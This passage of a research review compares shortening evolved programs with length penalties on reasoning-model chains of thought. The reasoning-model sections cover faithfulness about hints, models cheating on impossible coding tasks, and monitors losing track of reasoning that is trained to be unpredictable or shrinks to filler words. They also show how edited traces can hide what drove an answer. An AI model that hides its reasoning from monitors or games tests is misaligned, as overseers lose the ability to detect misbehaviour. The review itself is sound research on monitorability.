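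The two definitions gave opposite trends on Arora and Zanette's own models. The keyword test reproduced nearly all of the original figures, but under the stricter test, faithfulness rose as the penalty increased. Both trends can be correct. Suppose that out of 100 switched answers, 60 mention the hint before compression and 20 of those admit relying on it, while afterwards 45 mention it and 30 of those admit relying on it. The keyword test would show a fall in faithfulness, and the stricter test would show a rise. A keyword is also less likely to appear in a shorter text, whatever the model relied on.

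Faithfulness also rose in Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, which the researchers trained themselves with Arora and Zanette's reward. The increase was roughly in line with the reduction in length. One possible explanation was that short answers had always been more faithful and the penalty just produced more of them. To test this, the researchers calculated how faithful the original Qwen model would have been if its answers had followed the new distribution of lengths. For the strongest penalty, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained, and they found no convincing cause for that part.

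A second test gave a similar result. The researchers showed the model its earlier reasoning and asked directly whether the hint had been a significant factor. They also asked the question in reverse, to control for a tendency to answer yes. The penalised model was more likely to report using the hint, even when given the original model's reasoning instead of its own.

The stricter definition is the better measure of faithfulness because it covers influence as well as vocabulary. But the evidence comes from small models and one family of artificial hints, and moving the hint within the prompt changed the rates considerably. The evidence also doesn't contradict Anwar and colleagues' result, because a model can leave out more of its working and still be more open about a hint.

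### Shortcuts that readers can and can't see

The same project found that compressed models took more shortcuts. In one task, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one, "independant". The original model recited every word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps of penalised training, accuracy was 84%. With about 100 attempts per model, that difference is a little over two standard errors, so it could still be chance. In half of its wrong answers, the compressed model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. When the researchers told it to go step by step, it returned to checking each word.

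Anyone reading the reasoning could have spotted that shortcut, because the text shows the model going paragraph by paragraph. A second shortcut appeared when the researchers asked the model to move one function out of a class and return the complete rewritten code. A more heavily compressed version of the model often made the change correctly but left out later parts of the class that needed no editing. A language model reading the reasoning couldn't predict these omissions, because the text didn't mention them. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part did need a change, the model's performance recovered fully.

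Compression also led the models to give users fewer refusals with reasons and more blunt ones on requests involving fraud and deception.

### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, tests readability in practice by measuring whether a second model, the monitor, can read the first model's reasoning and detect what it is doing. The tasks include impossible coding problems, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25.

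Across most models and tasks, longer reasoning gave higher scores. A monitor that saw only the reasoning also did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. During two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the scores largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning.

This doesn't show that a length penalty would lower the score by a similar amount. Guan and colleagues mostly varied length by changing the models' reasoning-effort setting, and a model on a higher setting does more work as well as writing more. A penalty might remove repetition that no monitor needs. But Guan and colleagues expect it to discourage any information the model doesn't need for its answer, and that could easily include signs of misbehaviour.

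In an experiment closer to this question, they rewarded a model for writing reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The monitoring score dropped sharply, apparently mostly because the reasoning became much shorter. Later in training, the length levelled off but the score kept falling, as some texts shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel".

A developer who wants readable reasoning and lower costs could also change the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model can come close to the same capability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. This approach is the opposite of compression, since the developer generates extra text in order to check it.

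### An edited trace is not the text the model used

Unlike a simplified program, a reasoning trace shortened after the fact doesn't replace the original, because the model produced its answer after writing the long version. The edited trace is a tidier account of that process, and it may leave out a step that changed the answer.

Suppose a model's reasoning reaches the answer B, mentions that a professor chose C, goes back and forth for three paragraphs and then arrives at an argument for C. An editor who keeps only the steps that lead to the final answer will delete B, the back-and-forth and probably the mention of the professor, leaving a clear and complete argument for C. A judge like the one Anwar and colleagues used might well score this version higher than the original, even though the edit has removed the real reason for the answer.

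The editing in TokenSkip and *Ring-Zero* doesn't guard against this, because a passage can look redundant in the finished argument and still have changed the answer. Rerunning the model on the edited text can't show whether the passage did, since an argument that is enough to produce C may not be the reason the model first chose C.

Readers already face a version of this problem with commercial models. Guan and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of their comparison because developers could get only summaries of the models' reasoning. A summary can save time, but it can't replace the original for finding out what influenced an answer. Anyone who edits a trace can avoid most of the risk by also keeping the full version.

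A length penalty avoids this gap because people read the text as the model wrote it before answering. However short the text is, the model could draw on it when answering. The text may still be incomplete or misleading.

### After retraining on edited traces

Once a model has learned to write short reasoning by training on shortened traces, it writes that reasoning before it answers, as it would under a length penalty. In that sense, people read the same text the model used, rather than a summary written afterwards.

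If the editor has removed every mention of hints and doubts from the training examples, the new model could learn to leave them out of its text while they still influence its answers. Alternatively, a model that never writes about a hint might rely on it less. The results for TokenSkip and *Ring-Zero* can't show which of these happens, because they cover accuracy, length and how comprehensible the text is.

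The closest evidence is from another of Guan and colleagues' training runs, which penalised reasoning that mentioned any of three topics, including cheating on the task. Monitoring became slightly harder on the impossible coding problems but not generally across the other tests. They suspect the effect was small because the three topics rarely came up during training. Training on edited traces could show a model what to leave out much more regularly, so this result is only weakly reassuring.

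## Can the two remedies be combined?

The two remedies can be combined in three main ways. A system can simplify programs while they are still evolving, delay a length penalty until training meets certain conditions, or alternate between learning and shortening. In most experiments, accuracy fell slightly or not at all, provided the shortening stopped in time. Few studies compare a combination with a single well-timed remedy, so it is less clear that combining them works better.

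### Learning simplification rules during the run

Aldeia, de França and La Cava (2024), in *Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing*, simplified symbolic regression programs as they evolved. Their system has no list of algebraic rules. It keeps a table of the subtrees it has seen, filed by their outputs, and works through each program as follows:

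1. Run the program on the training data and record the outputs of every subtree.
2. Convert each list of outputs into a 256-bit code, called a hash.
3. If the table already has an entry for that hash, and the outputs are within 0.01 of the stored ones, replace the subtree with the smallest one in the entry.
4. If the hash is new, add the subtree to the table.

The hash makes the search for similar subtrees fast. It treats a list of outputs as a direction in space and records, with one bit per plane, which side of 256 random planes that direction falls on. Two lists agree on any one bit with probability 1 − angle/180°, where the angle is the one between their directions. Lists half a degree apart share the whole hash about half the time, and lists five degrees apart share it less than once in 1,000. The hash doesn't depend on scale, so x and 2x have the same hash, and only the 0.01 threshold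 keeps the system from swapping them.

On a dataset about yachts, the system learned to replace x · x with x² and to drop the absolute value around a square. It also replaced max(x₅², x₀) with x₅², because the square was always larger in the training data. This last replacement is not algebraically valid in general and, as with the (> x 100) branch in the earlier example, may be wrong for new inputs.

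Aldeia and colleagues simplified the initial population and every child, on six datasets with 308 to 1,503 rows. They ran each method 30 times per dataset. All the runs, including those without simplification, used program size as one of two objectives, so the experiment tested the effect of adding simplification to size pressure.

The final programs were no smaller, probably because the search filled the space it had saved with more useful code. Error on unseen data was significantly lower on three datasets when the system simplified from the bottom of the tree upwards, but on only one when it started from the top. Complexity, a score that penalises nested functions such as logarithms and sines, fell on most of the datasets.

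The paper reports a median fall in error of 18% to 20%, which is probably too high, because it also reports a median fall in complexity of more than 100%. A positive score cannot fall by more than 100% of its starting value. If the percentages are instead relative to the simplified runs, complexity roughly halved and error fell by 15% to 17%.

Simplification may not be the only reason the error fell. The system fits the numerical constants in each program to the data, and it fitted them again after simplifying, whereas programs in the ordinary runs were fitted only once. The second fit could have reduced the error by itself, and it was also why the simplified runs took longer on five of the six datasets. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary programs a second fit too.

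Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, later built the method into a larger system that did well on public benchmarks. That system also uses new ways of choosing parents and fitting constants, so its results don't isolate the effect of simplification.

### Simplifying every fourth generation

Simplifying less often reduces the computation needed. In *Numerical Simplification for Bloat Control and Analysis of Building Blocks*, Kinzett, Johnston and Zhang evolved programs to classify coin images, wines and faces, with no limit on program size. They simplified the population after the first generation and every fourth generation after that, using either algebraic rules or numerical simplification. The numerical version needs little extra computation because the system records each node's lowest and highest output while measuring fitness.

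Both versions cut average program size by about 40% and computing time by between 18% and 74%, while error on unseen data hardly changed. When crossover produced 85% of the children, programs kept growing between clean-ups, though more slowly, but their size levelled off when mutation produced most of the children. Banzhaf and Bakurov instead found larger trees under heavy mutation, but Kinzett and colleagues limited the size of the subtrees that mutation could insert.

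Kinzett and colleagues also tracked building blocks, meaning small subtrees two or three levels deep, to see what simplification destroyed. Some blocks that had persisted in the ordinary runs disappeared, and new ones took their place. They conclude that the new blocks were more diverse and made up for the losses. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they judged diversity by looking at images of individual runs, and the three-level images don't distinguish addition from subtraction. They also inferred from the unchanged accuracy that the new blocks made up for the old ones.

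### Avoiding expressions the search has already tried

Equality graphs can also reduce redundancy without deleting anything from the record of the search. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* cites an earlier finding that only about 40% of the expressions visited by a simple GP system were unique when equivalent forms were counted as one. The paper's system, eggp, stores every expression it visits, along with some equivalent forms. During crossover, it picks a place to cut the first parent and considers only the pieces of the second parent that would create a new expression. If there are none, it keeps the first parent unchanged. Mutation works similarly.

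On 12 benchmark datasets with a limit of 50 nodes, the basic version of eggp produced models averaging 31 nodes, compared with 49 for ordinary GP. It also scored higher on a measure combining fit to unseen data with consistency between runs (0.52 against 0.46). On nine real-world datasets with limits of 20 or 30 nodes, the models were almost the same size, and eggp again scored somewhat higher (0.83 against 0.79). But eggp also set aside a third of its training data to measure fitness, which may explain part of the improvement.

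### Do these results answer the fear of premature convergence?

Aldeia and colleagues' runs partly answer the question of whether removing redundant code makes populations settle too early. If it did, the simplified runs should have stalled while the ordinary runs kept improving, but this generally didn't happen. With simplification, validation error was often lower from early in the run and stayed lower to the end. The exception was the yacht data, where simplifying from the top of the tree gave worse results than not simplifying at all.

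All these tests were regression or classification problems, where many small changes to a program bring some improvement. Unlike +c-Majority, none was designed to need several useless-looking additions in a row. A simplifier might keep removing such additions. Simplifying every fourth generation gives them a little time to become useful, but nobody in these studies tested whether the interval matters.

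The studies also don't compare simplifying throughout a run with simplifying only the final program, which is the comparison that would help a user most. Aldeia and colleagues list it as future work.

### Rewarding length first and penalising it later

For reasoning models, the trainer can make the length term depend on how learning is going. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, fit a straight line to recent training accuracy and use its slope, k, to decide when to change direction:

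length term = k · L / L_ref, while k ≥ β

length term = −α · t · L / L_ref, once k < β

L is the number of tokens in the response that a separate scoring function rates as significant, and L_ref is the number in a reference response. α sets the strength of the penalty. Progress counts as slow enough once the slope falls below the threshold β, and t is the number of training steps since that first happened, so the penalty keeps getting stronger as long as training continues.

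The "dynamic length reward" applies only to wrong answers and can at most cancel a fixed deduction, so a wrong answer never scores above zero. The early bonus also looks very small. If accuracy climbs from 40% to 50% over 50 steps, k is 0.002, so a wrong answer one and a half times the reference length gains 0.003. In practice, the schedule may work mainly as a delayed penalty.

Liu, Cao and colleagues combine it with a separate penalty on insignificant tokens, which applies from the start to right and wrong answers alike. They tested each part on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets:

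| Test | No length term | Schedule alone | Insignificant-token penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81.4% (2,771) | 79.0% (2,204) | 81.4% (1,734) | 82.2% (894) |
| GSM8K | 85.4% (1,310) | 84.3% (955) | 86.7% (742) | 87.0% (563) |
| TheoremQA | 32.3% (4,146) | 33.9% (2,632) | 36.0% (2,841) | 36.8% (1,648) |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% (6,961) | 30.0% (5,047) | 40.0% (5,138) | 33.3% (2,943) |

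The full method produced much shorter responses than training without a length term, with no loss of accuracy. The schedule alone did worse on two tests and better on the other two, and its gain on the AIME was one question out of 30. These results are weak evidence that the change of direction helps. The table also doesn't include a version that penalised significant tokens from the first step, which would be needed to test the effect of timing.

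### A penalty that switches on only when three conditions hold

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, call their version a lazy length penalty. It affects a response only under these conditions:

- The answer is correct.
- The response is more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct response to the same question. In their logic experiments the allowance was 200 tokens.
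- Accuracy on the current batch of questions is no more than a set margin below the best so far, which was five percentage points in the logic experiments.

When accuracy is high enough, correct responses within the allowance receive a bonus of 0.5. Beyond it, the term is

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where both extremes come from the correct responses. With an allowance of 200 tokens, four correct responses of 400, 600, 800 and 1,600 tokens get 0.5, 0.5, 0.17 and −0.5. There is a sudden drop at the edge of the allowance, since a response of 601 tokens would get only 0.33. Unlike the all-correct gate, this penalty still applies when other answers in the group are wrong.

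The accuracy condition detects setbacks, so the word "lazy" doesn't quite describe it. The penalty is on at the first step, when current accuracy is by definition the best so far, and it stays on for as long as accuracy rises smoothly, even if the model is still learning fast. Yuan and colleagues report that the penalty was often off early in training, presumably because accuracy was jumping up and down.

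They tested it on logic puzzles and in three existing training set-ups for mathematics. Their comparison includes a second-phase version, which trains without a length term and then adds the length reward from Kimi k1.5. The table gives average accuracy, with the final response length in tokens in brackets:

| Training set-up | No length term | Second-phase penalty | Lazy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
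| Logic-RL | 79% (2,632) | 82% (763) | 93% (535) |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2% (3,072) | 46.8% (1,678) | 48.0% (1,700) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0% (840) | 43.3% (621) | 42.9% (670) |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2% (791) | 42.8% (601) | 43.9% (620) |

This is unusually close to a direct comparison of the two remedies, because each pair started from the same model and, in mathematics, ended at similar lengths. The two methods performed about equally well in mathematics, where the lazy penalty's lead on DeepScaleR comes entirely from two more correct answers on AIME. The lazy penalty did far better on the logic puzzles, but the two methods also use different penalty formulas, so timing may not explain the difference.

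The lazy penalty has a clearer advantage in the number of tokens used in training. Averaged over the run, responses were 40% shorter on the logic puzzles and 11% to 33% shorter in mathematics. Shortening responses in a second phase can't reduce the number of tokens already used in the first.

Yuan and colleagues also applied the Kimi k1.5 length reward to the logic puzzles from the first step. Responses quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell, which resembles the failure of the early parity checkpoint. Restricting the penalty to correct answers was enough to prevent the worst of the collapse, even with no condition on timing, so penalising wrong answers probably caused much of it. The other two conditions made training steadier. Removing the allowance reduced accuracy, and keeping the penalty on regardless of setbacks could also reduce it.

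### Alternating between accuracy and compression

Another approach is to train for accuracy and brevity in separate phases. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) first train for accuracy alone, then compress with the all-correct gate that Anwar and colleagues later adapted, and then return to training for accuracy.

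Their main experiment compressed MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Xiaomi. Only 10% of each batch was for compression, and the rest continued ordinary training. The cost depended heavily on when they stopped:

| Training steps | Length saved | AIME accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy lost per further 10 points of length saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
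| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Removing the first fifth of the length barely lowered the score. Each later cut lowered it several times as much, except the last, where the loss of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

Li and colleagues also tried truncating responses at a target length, instead of lowering their reward, once the model had mastered a question. Training became unstable, as the updates exploded in size, entropy collapsed and accuracy fell sharply. Responses got longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition. Li and colleagues blame the abrupt change truncation makes to the responses the model learns from, and conclude that compression has to be gradual.

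That conclusion is too general, because *DLER* used truncation successfully, with a fixed limit and several changes to the algorithm. In the failed version, each question had its own target based on the model's recent responses, so the target could move during training. This may have added to the instability, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

### What happens to the savings afterwards

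Returning to accuracy training restored most of the length that compression had removed. Fifteen steps of compression made Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses 21% shorter, but after the next 145 steps of accuracy training they were only 10% shorter than at the start. After a second round, the model was just over one point more accurate than at the start, and its responses were only 3% shorter. MiMo-7B-RL also finished about one point more accurate, with responses 3% shorter, after an earlier reduction of 16%. The reductions of 20% to 40% in the paper's abstract therefore apply only if training stops after compression.

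The gain in accuracy may come simply from more training. Qwen3-30B-A3B had 425 more steps of accuracy training after its first compression phase, and the results don't include a run that spent the same number of steps on accuracy alone.

The model's shortest responses, which were to easy questions, did stay short through the accuracy phases. During compression, the Qwen model wrote in fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd", but it largely went back to ordinary sentences afterwards. This is another sign that some lost legibility can be recovered, though recovering it uses up some of the tokens saved.

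Compression training on mathematics alone also shortened responses to coding problems by 32%. Accuracy on those problems rose by 3.7 points, because about 18% of the responses that had previously run past the length limit now fitted within it. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compressed a much larger model's attempts to repair software. The average attempt fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200, and the share of problems solved fell from 72.1% to 70.3%.

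Every run that kept compressing for too long collapsed, and it collapsed sooner when more of the batch was used for compression. The model then gave wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned that a short wrong answer got a higher reward than a long correct one. Their own formula rules this out, since a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one never scores less. A more likely explanation, based on another part of their account, is that the habit of writing briefly spreads from easy questions to hard ones, and once all the answers to a question are wrong, GRPO has no signal to correct it.

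### Choices for someone running a search

Whether to shorten programs or responses during the run depends first on whether their size is holding the search back. In GP, the relevant measure is how much of the run is spent evaluating large programs. In reinforcement learning, it is how many rollouts hit the token limit and how much compute goes on long responses to questions the model already answers reliably. If these figures are high, shortening during the run can save more computation than it uses, as it did for Kinzett and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues. If the only problem is an untidy final program, there is little reason to interfere with the search.

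For a reasoning model, it also matters whether accuracy has levelled off. The slope that Liu, Cao and colleagues calculate is a reasonable measure of this, and the lazy penalty's accuracy condition is a useful addition because it responds when accuracy drops. A flat slope isn't enough by itself, because a model can stop improving without having learned a shorter method, and the early parity checkpoint failed because it hadn't learned one. The trainer can check for a shorter method directly by counting how many questions already have a correct response much shorter than average.

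Leaving simplification until afterwards makes most sense when the result can be checked reliably. A researcher can rewrite evolved formulas algebraically after the run, and Lean can verify every shortened proof. When the check is a set of ordinary test cases, it is worth holding some back so that the simplifier can't delete code just because the training cases never needed it. A reasoning model has no equivalent check, so its developer should shorten its reasoning in small steps and track accuracy on hard questions separately from the average.

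Several signs suggest that the pressure is already too strong:

- In GP, the population fills with tiny programs while the best fitness stops improving or gets worse.
- In reinforcement learning, accuracy keeps falling over several checks while responses are still getting shorter. This is where Li and colleagues stop.
- Each further cut in length costs much more accuracy than the one before, as it did in their experiment after the first 19%.
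- The model starts answering hard questions with little or no reasoning.
- Under truncation, the updates suddenly become very large or the responses begin to repeat themselves.

In Li and colleagues' runs, words such as "but" and "however" became rarer during every compression phase and returned afterwards, including when accuracy held up, so a fall in these words is not by itself a warning sign.

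It is safer to end the compression phase slightly early. When Li and colleagues switched MiMo-7B-RL back to accuracy training, its responses kept getting shorter for a while because the optimiser still had momentum from the compression phase. Accuracy began to recover after 15 steps, and length began to rise again after 25.
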